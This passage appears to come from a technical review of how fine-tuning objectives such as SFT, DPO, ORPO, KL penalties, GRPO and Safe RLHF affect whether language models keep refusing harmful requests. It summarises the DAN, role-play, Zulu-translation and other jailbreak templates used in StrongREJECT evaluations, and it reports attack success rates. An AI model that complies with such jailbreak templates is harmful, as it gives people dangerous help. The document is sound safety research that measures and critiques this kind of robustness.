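Inoculation prompting adds a request for some undesirable behaviour to some of the training prompts, half of them in this study. It was designed for data that contain a bad trait, as in emergent misalignment. If the training prompt requests the trait, the model is less likely to learn to show it without such a request.

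Conditional fine-tuning marks training text as "good" or "bad" so that the model learns to produce either kind on cue. It adapts a method that Korbak, Shi and colleagues found to be the best of the pretraining objectives they tried in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). In the version that *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes, a sentence or line gets the good marker if its reward reaches a threshold. At test time, the prompt starts with the good marker, and the software stops the model from generating the bad one. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the method gives little protection in ordinary use because nothing actively suppresses unsafe responses.

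Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it from the usual RLHF objective, which maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy for that objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

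Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, which leaves a loss with no separate reward model. Let $\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the amount by which training has changed a response's log-probability. The loss is then

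$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. DPO therefore has a KL constraint built into its derivation, but the loss on a fixed set of pairs enforces it only loosely. If training lowers the log-probability of both responses by 5 nats, the loss doesn't change, although each response has become about 148 times less likely.

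Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also uses pairs but needs no reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, add a preference term to the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{P}{1-P}.$$

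$P$ is the response's probability, normalized for its length. The supervised term trains the model on the preferred responses, and the second term lowers the probability of the rejected ones. Hong and colleagues added the second term because supervised training alone does not penalize rejected responses. When they trained a small model only on preferred responses, the probability of the rejected ones rose as well. Hong and colleagues used weights $\lambda$ of 0.1 to 0.25 for their main models, and Vennemeyer and colleagues used 0.05.

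### Tasks, jailbreaks and training budgets

The main model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with some runs repeated on other model families. It learned one of four tasks: GSM8K mathematics, engineering questions from SuperGPQA (a set of graduate-level exam questions), legal reasoning, or cybersecurity advice. A program can check the mathematics and engineering answers. For the other two tasks, a judge model scored each response from 1 to 100 against a reference answer.

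Every run used LoRA at rank 16, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and batches of two examples. Training stopped after a fixed token budget, which ranged from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. If a GSM8K problem and its solution take about 200 tokens, the smallest budget covers about 125 problems in about 60 updates. The largest covers about 4,000 problems, roughly half of the training set, so even the study's "large" budgets are modest by the standards of commercial fine-tuning.

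To measure safety, Vennemeyer and colleagues put harmful requests through five jailbreak templates:

| Jailbreak | What it adds to the harmful request |
|---|---|
| Happy-to-Help | An instruction to begin the reply with a cheerful offer of help |
| DAN ("Do Anything Now") | A long description of a second persona that has no rules |
| Role-play | A statement that the model is playing an unrestricted assistant |
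| Wikipedia | An instruction to write an encyclopedia article on the topic |
| Zulu | An instruction to translate the request into Zulu and then respond to it |

The prompts and the scoring come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built because many earlier judges counted any reply without a refusal as a successful attack. It has 313 prompts in six categories. The rubric behind its evaluator is

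$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2},$$

with both quality ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a small model that Souly and colleagues had trained to imitate these scores.

If the reported ASR is a direct average of the scores, it is not simply the share of answers that are harmful. A model that complies often but answers badly can score the same as one that seldom complies. For example, one fully useful answer and nine refusals would give 10%, and so would four vague answers scoring 0.25 each and six refusals.

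The personality test covers three antisocial traits known as the Dark Triad. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) describes Machiavellianism as strategic manipulation and lying, narcissism as grandiosity and entitlement, and psychopathy as impulsivity and lack of empathy. Vennemeyer and colleagues took test questions for these traits from an Anthropic collection and measured the probability that the model gives the answer a person with the trait would give. They call a rise in this probability after fine-tuning "persona drift".

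### How the objectives separate as training grows

At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, ASR was similar under all six objectives, although task performance already differed. From 200,000 tokens upward the objectives separated. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the pattern at large budgets as follows:

| Objective | Success of jailbreaks | Persona drift |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Rises steeply | Largest |
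| DPO | Rises much as under supervised fine-tuning | Present |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Only slightly reduced | Reduced but present |
| Inoculation prompting | Lower than under supervised fine-tuning | Close to supervised fine-tuning |
| ORPO | Lowest | None measurable |
| KL regularization | Substantially reduced | None measurable |

The similarity in short runs is unsurprising because all six versions start from the same weights, and sixty small updates give them little chance to diverge. The KL penalty, like the distillation loss, also starts at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is zero. The first update is therefore the same as under plain tuning, and the penalty affects training only after the model has changed.

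At 800,000 tokens on GSM8K, ORPO was slightly safer than inoculation prompting (ASR of 8.7% versus 9.3%) but much less accurate (60.0% versus 73.5%). A large accuracy gap remained on GSM8K even at the largest training budget Vennemeyer and colleagues describe, although they expected more training to make up for ORPO's slower learning. They recommend inoculation prompting as a practical default because it needs no extra data and reduces accuracy only slightly.

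The original explanation for inoculation prompting doesn't account for its success on harmless data, because correct solutions to mathematics problems contain no bad trait to inoculate against. If the answers stay the same when the bad instruction is added, the model practices ignoring such an instruction and doing the task. Several of the jailbreaks, particularly DAN and role-play, also wrap a request in an instruction to misbehave. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly suggest that the method helps mainly when a prompt resembles a known type of attack.

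### KL regularization and plain tuning on jailbreaks

The comparison between KL regularization and supervised fine-tuning is the cleanest in the study because their losses differ by a single term. It also provides evidence against the main claim. On GSM8K, models trained with a KL penalty had an average attack success rate of 11.5% across attacks and training budgets, compared with 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning. The two averages were close on the other three tasks.

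Averaging ASR over budgets can hide differences in how fast it grows. In an invented example, plain tuning gives ASRs of 4, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 17% at six successive budgets, while KL regularization gives 11.5% at each. These figures match both averages, but the KL model ends with an ASR 5.5 points lower. The growth curves could therefore support a claim that the penalty slows the rise in ASR, even though the KL model's average is higher.

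They cannot also support the claim that all the objectives start out alike. If the KL models were safer than the plainly tuned ones at the large budgets, they must have been less safe at the others, by more than 3 points on average. In the invented series, the gap at the smallest budget is 7.5 points. The penalty is very unlikely to have caused that gap, because it has almost no effect in the first updates. On the three tasks with similar averages, any advantage late in training also implies a matching disadvantage earlier.

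Averaging over attacks could also hide differences between them. A KL penalty could help against DAN but do worse against, say, the Wikipedia prompt. The paper's main text shows the growth curve for DAN, and an appendix covers the other attacks. A gain against DAN alone would be narrower than a general gain in robustness, which matters because a provider cannot choose which jailbreak its users will try.

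The scoring may explain part of the GSM8K result. Solutions to school mathematics problems are short, so a model trained on them without a KL penalty may become terse in general, and its harmful answers would then lose points for lacking detail. A KL penalty that preserved the reference model's fuller style would also keep harmful answers detailed, which would raise the score even if the model complied no more often. Reporting refusals separately from answer quality would test this explanation.

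### The KL formula and its coefficient

As printed, the KL objective subtracts the penalty from the supervised loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Training minimizes this quantity, so the formula would reward the model for moving away from the reference, and the loss could fall without limit as the model moved further away. The minus sign may have come from reinforcement learning, where it is correct because training maximizes reward minus the penalty.

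A misprint is more likely than a mistake in the experiment. The paper's appendix describes the term as penalizing divergence from a frozen reference model, and the stable personality scores fit a penalty better than a reward for drifting. The paper's printed DPO and ORPO losses also differ from the standard versions. The DPO loss leaves out the reference model, and the ORPO loss compares log-probabilities where Hong and colleagues compare log-odds. The ORPO change matters if the code follows the printed formula, because for length-normalized probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the difference is 1.39 in log-probability and 2.77 in log-odds.

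The KL coefficient may also be too small to affect training much. If the tuned model diverged from the reference by 0.5 nats per token, which is a large shift, a penalty averaged over tokens with $\beta = 0.001$ would add only 0.0005 to the loss. An improvement of 0.01 nats per token on the task would be twenty times larger. KL regularization would then be nearly the same as plain tuning. The 3-point gap on GSM8K would mostly reflect chance differences between runs, and the 0.6-point gap between ORPO and inoculation prompting would be weak evidence that those two methods differ.

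If the code sums the divergence over a 120-token solution but averages the task loss, the same shift adds 0.06 to the loss, which is enough to restrain training. The coefficient alone therefore doesn't determine how strong the penalty was. Runs with different values of $\beta$ would show whether the penalty affected ASR and how much it reduced accuracy.

### Unequal safety information

The preference methods, DPO and ORPO, had an advantage over the other objectives. They need a rejected response for every prompt, and Vennemeyer and colleagues used unsafe responses, so both methods received examples of what not to say. Supervised fine-tuning and KL regularization learned only from the task answers. The study therefore compares the objectives on the same tasks but with different safety information.

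This matters most for ORPO, which had the lowest ASR at large budgets. Its result could come from the form of the loss, the unsafe examples, or both. DPO also received unsafe examples and still grew more vulnerable, so they do not guarantee safety. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO's supervised term anchors the model while DPO lets its outputs shift. This is consistent with DPO's loss, which stays the same when the log-probabilities of both responses fall equally. But it explains only why ORPO did better than DPO, not whether ORPO would do better than supervised fine-tuning without the unsafe examples.

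Training ORPO with rejected responses that are wrong but not unsafe, such as faulty mathematics, would remove the safety information while keeping the same loss function. Safety replay could add that information to plain fine-tuning by including refusals of the requests that the unsafe responses answer. A KL penalty could use those requests as additional prompts. The study did not include safety replay among its six objectives, so it cannot show how KL regularization compares with replay.

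Vennemeyer and colleagues also don't measure over-refusal. They assess task performance, jailbreaks and personality, none of which would show whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests. An objective that makes unsafe responses less likely may well cause over-refusal, as supervised replay did in the experiments of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado.

### Persona drift

KL regularization's best result was on the personality test. Under supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, agreement with Dark Triad answers changed little at small and medium budgets but rose clearly at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. With a KL penalty or ORPO, the scores stayed statistically indistinguishable from the base model's at every budget. Scores drifted less after training on legal reasoning, and KL regularization and ORPO were again among the most stable objectives.

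Models trained with inoculation prompting resisted jailbreaks better than plainly tuned ones but drifted about as much. (Elsewhere the paper lists the method, along with conditional fine-tuning, as reducing drift, which is hard to reconcile with this result.) Personality questions contain no instruction to misbehave, so learning to ignore such instructions doesn't help a model on this test. A KL penalty limits change in all outputs, including those that jailbreaks don't target, which may be why it performed well on the personality test and poorly on the jailbreak test.

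If the penalty prevented drift that plain tuning caused, it had a meaningful effect despite its small coefficient. The higher ASR on GSM8K is then harder to dismiss as chance variation between two nearly identical procedures. Repeated training runs would help to distinguish an effect of the penalty from chance. The confidence intervals for the legal and cybersecurity scores cover only variation between evaluation examples, not between training runs.

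Even a real increase in Dark Triad answers is weak evidence of how a model would behave with users, because the test records its answers to questions about traits, not whether it manipulates anyone. Scores for toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed largely stable under most objectives, so Vennemeyer and colleagues interpret the drift as a specific change rather than general misalignment. They caution that stable scores on these three traits do not establish that a model's overall alignment is intact.

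## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty compared with supervised fine-tuning

Every objective in Vennemeyer and colleagues' comparison trains the model on a fixed set of written responses. Reinforcement learning trains the model on responses it has just generated, and this difference may affect safety more than the KL penalty does. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared six models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code with two trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The supervised models complied with harmful requests far more often than before fine-tuning, while the average compliance rate of the other six fell slightly. Cho and colleagues attribute the reinforcement learning result to the kind of reward, and they offer a theory in which the KL penalty limits any loss of safety. Their experiments do not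 vary the reward or the penalty in a way that would test these explanations.

### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute without a human rater or a reward model. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it runs tests. The reward $f(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) maximizes

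$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Unlike constrained reinforcement learning, this method has no safety constraint in its objective, so only the KL penalty or the way the model learns can preserve refusals.

Five of the six models learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) lists them, its parts are a group-relative advantage, clipping and a KL term. The model generates several responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an advantage, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

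$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while clipping limits how much one update can change their probabilities. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update for that prompt. The sixth model was trained with REINFORCE++, a related algorithm.

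GRPO therefore differs from plain supervised fine-tuning in at least two ways that could protect safety. It has a KL penalty, and it trains on data generated by the current model (on-policy data).

### Eight models and 1,418 harmful prompts

All eight models derive from the Qwen2.5 family. Cho and colleagues trained three of the six reinforcement-learning models. They downloaded the other three and the two supervised models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B.

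They tested every model on five sets of harmful prompts: 178 instructions to produce hate speech (I-CoNa), 40 prompts on polarizing topics such as immigration (I-Controversial), 100 involving physical danger (I-PhysicalSafety), 100 harmful questions (Q-Harm) and 1,000 varied prompts from BeaverTails. Two automatic judges scored the answers: a small DeBERTa model that predicts a harmfulness score from 0 to 4, and the HarmBench classifier, which gives the attack success rate (ASR).

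In a paired analysis, Cho and colleagues subtracted the starting model's result on each prompt from the fine-tuned model's, so that differences in prompt difficulty cancel out. Across the six reinforcement-learning models, the harmfulness score fell by 0.019 and the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. Across the two supervised models, the score rose by 0.828 and the rate by 24.8 points.

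The only direct comparison between the two kinds of training is at 32 billion parameters, where one reinforcement-learning model and both supervised models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The HarmBench classifier judged these shares of their answers harmful:

| Prompt set | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | OpenThinker | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 50.3% |
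| I-CoNa | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| I-Controversial | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| I-PhysicalSafety | 16.0% | 14.0% | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| Q-Harm | 10.0% | 12.0% | 33.0% | 45.0% |

The reinforcement-learning model is much safer than s1.1 on every set and safer than OpenThinker on all but I-CoNa. But it is less safe than its starting model on BeaverTails, by far the largest set, so "maintains safety" is too strong a description of this model. The 5.8-point rise there is almost four times its standard error, even without the extra precision of a paired comparison. The DeBERTa score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35.

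### What the average conceals

We average each model's ASR across the sets, weighting each set by its number of prompts. With this weighting, the average changes agree with the pooled figures that Cho and colleagues report. The next table lists these rates with accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Starting model | Training | ASR before | ASR after | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
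|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% | 64.6% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, maths | 59.8% | 51.0% | 63.6% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, maths | 59.8% | 39.4% | 63.6% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | 77.2% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
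| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | 81.6% | 91.6% |

The pooled 3.2-point fall in ASR comes entirely from the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. ASR rose in each of the other four runs, by 2.4 points on average. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a poor test of whether training preserves safety, because it answered three in five harmful prompts before training. The three runs that started from instruction-tuned models are more relevant. ASR rose in all three, but the increases were small, and the average change was almost zero (+0.02) when scored with the DeBERTa judge.

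The confidence interval for the pooled change in ASR, from −4.1 to −2.3 points, is narrow because it appears to count each of about 8,500 pairs of answers as a separate observation. That is appropriate for describing these six models, but a provider wants to predict the next training run, and for that purpose each run is one observation. The changes across runs have a standard deviation of almost 10 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −13 to +7. The paper's significance tests don't settle the question either, because they test only for an increase in harm. A p-value near 1 means there is no evidence of an average increase across the pooled runs, but it doesn't show that each run preserved safety.

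The models differ even more in how much they learned than in safety. At 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning solved three more of the 500 MATH500 problems than the starting model, while OpenThinker solved 58 more. On AIME24, which has 30 harder competition problems, the starting model scored 13.3%, the reinforcement learning model 16.7%, s1.1 53.3% and OpenThinker 60.0%. A model that has barely changed is likely to keep its refusals whatever the training method. Both reinforcement learning runs with large MATH500 gains started from models without instruction tuning, so no run in the study combines a large gain in mathematics with preserved refusals.

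(The accuracy results list the REINFORCE++ model under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If that were its true starting point, its ASR would have risen by 25 points. The model descriptions name Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, and the pooled average works out only with that model.)

The supervised models also learned from different data. OpenThinker was trained on about 114,000 examples and s1.1 on a separate curated collection. Cho and colleagues say in one place that they trained their own models on GSM8K, and in another that they used the MATH training set. The 15 to 34 points of lost safety could come from the supervised loss, the examples, the larger amount of learning, or all three. OpenThinker and s1.1 differ by 19 points although both used supervised fine-tuning, so the method alone does not determine the result.

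Writing out long reasoning may reduce safety even without any change to the weights. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode users can turn on or off. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across all four model sizes, although the increase for the largest model fell just short of statistical significance. Counting unsafe content in the reasoning as well, the increases were 5.2 to 13.4 points. OpenThinker and s1.1 learned from reasoning examples, so part of their rise in ASR may come from writing out reasoning rather than from forgetting safety training. The effect of writing out reasoning is too small to explain the whole rise for s1.1.

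### How reward changes the reference model's responses

Cho and colleagues' theory treats each response as following one of a finite number of paths $r$, each with a fixed probability $g_x(r)$ of being correct and a fixed probability $s_x(r)$ of being safe. The policy that maximizes $J$ has the form from which Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO, with correctness as the reward:

$$\pi^*(r \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\,w_x(r)}{Z(x)}, \qquad w_x(r) = e^{g_x(r)/\beta},$$

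where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A path that the reference model never takes stays at probability zero, and paths that succeed more often gain probability from those that fail.

The average safety of the responses to a prompt then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s_x] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s_x] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s_x, w_x)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w_x]}.$$

Cho and colleagues prove an equality, although they present it as an upper bound on the size of the drift. If correct responses tend to be less safe than incorrect ones, the covariance is negative and safety falls. If correctness and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

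For the case without independence, they derive a second bound from the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each path's probability:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s_x] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s_x]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. One earns the reward and is unsafe, the other earns nothing and is safe, and $\beta = 1$. The weights are $e \approx 2.72$ and 1, so the safe response ends with a probability of

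$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 2.72 + 0.5\times 1} \approx 0.27.$$

Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.27, a drift of 0.23. The covariance formula gives the same change, since the covariance of −0.43 divided by the mean weight of 1.86 is −0.23. The probabilities change by 46% of their original values in opposite directions, so the chi-squared bound on the drift is 0.46, twice the true drift. The bound could always be halved, because a probability of safety lies between 0 and 1 and its standard deviation therefore cannot exceed 0.5. In this example the halved bound equals the true drift.

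These bounds become useless at the penalties used in the experiments. Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model, so the rewarded response in the example would get a weight of $e^{1000}$. Its probability would be practically 1, safety would fall from 0.50 to zero, and the chi-squared bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. However, the formula describes the policy after perfect optimization, and real training stops long before then.

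### Why the theorem does not cover harmful prompts

The theory assumes that safety and correctness are independent, but Cho and colleagues never measure whether they are. The assumption hardly matters on mathematics problems, where nearly every response is safe and training has almost no unsafe behaviour to reinforce. However, safe responses to these problems don't show whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

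The training prompts $D$ are all mathematics or coding problems, so two models that solve them perfectly get the same value of $J$ even if one refuses every harmful request and the other complies with every one. The theorem therefore cannot show which model training will produce. The proof also finds the best response distribution separately for each prompt, but a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning mathematics can change its answers to harmful requests.

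Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward can ensure independence if it is zero outside the target task. This would work if $D$ contained harmful prompts, because every response to them would earn the same reward and the best policy on those prompts would match the reference model. But the protection would then come from applying the KL penalty to harmful prompts, which they did not do in their runs.

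### On-policy data or the KL penalty

Cho and colleagues used a KL penalty in every run, always with a coefficient of 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. *PrAg-PO* (2026) gives 0.04 as the original GRPO setting in TRL, a common training library, which is 40 to 400 times as large. At a coefficient of 0.0001, a divergence of 10 nats on a response reduces the reward by 0.001, while a correct answer earns 1. The penalty was probably too weak to restrain these models much, so something else must explain why their safety declined only slightly.

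Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that GRPO causes little forgetting even without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with the same prompts for GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, then compared how much earlier ability the models kept at equal performance on the new task. This avoids the unequal learning in Cho and colleagues' comparison. As the models learned the new task, their scores on earlier tasks barely changed under GRPO but dropped under supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

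GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in its on-policy data and also in its use of wrong answers, which it makes less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two features with four objectives on the chemistry task:

| Objective | Source of the responses | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model | No | Low |
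| SimPO | Fixed data | Yes | High |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed data | No | High |

The source of the responses decided the outcome, which Shenfeld and colleagues explain by how far each method moves the model. Suppose a model gives four answers to a question with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two are correct. Reinforcement learning can make the model always correct by raising those two to 0.8 and 0.2, which keeps their original ratio and gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original model. A supervised dataset that happens to contain only the second answer also makes the model answer correctly, but it pulls that answer's probability towards 1, where the divergence is 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a reward of 0 or 1 and under simplifying conditions, that reinforcement learning converges to the correct policy closest to the starting model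 in KL divergence.

KL divergence can therefore matter for forgetting even without a KL penalty. The divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. Supervised fine-tuning on answers chosen to minimize the divergence made the classifier forget even less than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning can thus avoid much of the forgetting if the training answers stay close to what the model would have written.

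Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the KL penalty directly. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average drop on tasks the models had not been trained on. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning lowered its average score on the other tasks by 38.5 points, whereas GRPO raised it by 0.2. They then ran GRPO without a KL penalty and with a coefficient of 0.05, which is at least 50 times as strong as Cho and colleagues' penalty. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar with and without the penalty in every case except Llama models trained on instruction following.

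The training data also have to be updated as the model changes. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers sampled once, from the initial model, still caused severe forgetting. Sampling new answers from the current model at the start of each pass over the data left little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than generating responses at every step, and a provider could adopt it without a full reinforcement-learning system.

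The two studies disagree about how closely forgetting follows KL divergence. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. In one pair of supervised runs on Llama-3.2-1B, the model that diverged more (48.4 versus 39.3) lost less on other tasks (28.9 points versus 34.6). Both studies nevertheless identify on-policy data as the main reason reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities, and neither finds that it needs an explicit KL penalty to retain most of them.

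It is less certain whether this extends to refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues tested earlier tasks covering reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and code, but not harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but reported them only as part of an average over five tasks. That average fell by 3.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B after instruction-following training with GRPO, which could mean a loss of 17 points on one safety dataset and none elsewhere. Separate safety scores would be especially informative here because the KL penalty did affect the results for this combination of model and task.

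A KL penalty strong enough to matter can lower task performance. *PrAg-PO* found that larger coefficients delayed the collapse of GRPO training but left accuracy much lower. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), by contrast, removing the KL term from GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B raised average accuracy only from 53.4% to 54.0%. Neither experiment measured safety, so they show only how the penalty might affect task performance.

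### Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning that reduced safety

On-policy training does not guarantee that a model keeps its safe behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared released reasoning models, grouped by training method, with the instruction-tuned models they came from. It measured toxicity by giving the models 1,200 text openings likely to draw toxic continuations.

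| Expected toxicity | Instruction-tuned | GRPO-style training | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 17.7% | 31.4% | 41.9% |
| System prompt that forbids toxic text | 13.5% | 20.9% | 40.9% |

Reinforcement learning did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, as in Cho and colleagues' comparison, but it still increased toxicity by more than half in both conditions. The order reversed for stereotyping, where the GRPO-style models had the largest increase of any group. These figures are averages over released models trained on different data, so they don't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Producing toxic text or stereotypes is also a different failure from complying with a dangerous request. Still, the results show that a small change in ASR would not rule out damage to other safe behaviour.

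The choice of reinforcement-learning task can greatly affect a model's safety. Latif and colleagues tested five versions of OLMo 3 7B that developers had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The rate was 55.7% for the version trained on general tasks, 35.1% for mathematics, 25.7% for code, 20.2% for a mixture and 10.3% for instruction following. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the mathematics version was less safe than the base model, with unsafe rates of 39.2% and 35.4% respectively. Training with a checkable reward can therefore make a model more or less safe, although these versions started from a base model, which has few trained refusals to lose.

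OLMo 3's main instruction-tuned version is closer to a customer's situation because it went through supervised safety training before reinforcement learning. Its unsafe rate rose from 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning to 3.9% in the final model on SORRY-Bench, and from 4.8% to 9.8% on AILuminate. But the developers applied DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Latif and colleagues found that the rate rose at that step. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate on SORRY-Bench, so it did not cause the overall increase on that benchmark.

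## Reinforcement learning with a separate safety constraint

A reward for correct mathematics or code does not measure harm, so training on it preserves a model's refusals, if at all, only as a side effect. Constrained reinforcement learning measures harm separately during training and penalizes it more heavily when it exceeds a set limit. Most work that applies this approach to language models builds on Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, or proposes an alternative to it. Nearly all of that work tests whether training can make a model safe, rather than whether a safe model stays safe while it learns something new.

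### The steps of Safe RLHF

The method starts with separate judgements of each response's helpfulness and harmlessness. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they ranked the two qualities separately (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than when they gave one overall ranking (61.7%).

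A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and from a label on each response, which counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. If $y_h$ is the more harmful of two responses and $y_s$ the less harmful, the cost model minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(y_h)-c(y_s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_h\,c(y_h)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_s\,c(y_s)\big)\big],$$

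where $s_h$ and $s_s$ are +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term gives the more harmful response the higher cost. The second places the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero, which gives a limit on the cost a meaning. When Dai and colleagues used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost instead, training reduced harm much less.

The language model then generates responses, both models score them, and reinforcement learning solves

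$$\max_\theta\,\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mu\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-\ell\big).$$

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the same expression in slightly different notation. The multiplier $\mu$ sets how heavily harm is penalized. The inner minimization raises $\mu$ while the mean cost exceeds the limit $\ell$ and lowers it towards zero once the cost is below the limit, so that training can focus on reward.

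The full training loss also contains a KL penalty and a replay term, so Safe RLHF uses all three families of methods. However, the replay examples come from Alpaca and protect general ability, not refusals. Dai and colleagues varied the annotation scheme, the cost model and the weighting of cost in their comparisons, but not the KL penalty or the replay, so their results cannot show which of the three methods kept the model safe.

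Safe RLHF was applied for three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model with instruction tuning but no dedicated safety training. By human labels, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model and added successful attacks to the training prompts. The improvement therefore comes from the whole procedure, including the new prompts and the retrained cost models.

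### One update of the multiplier

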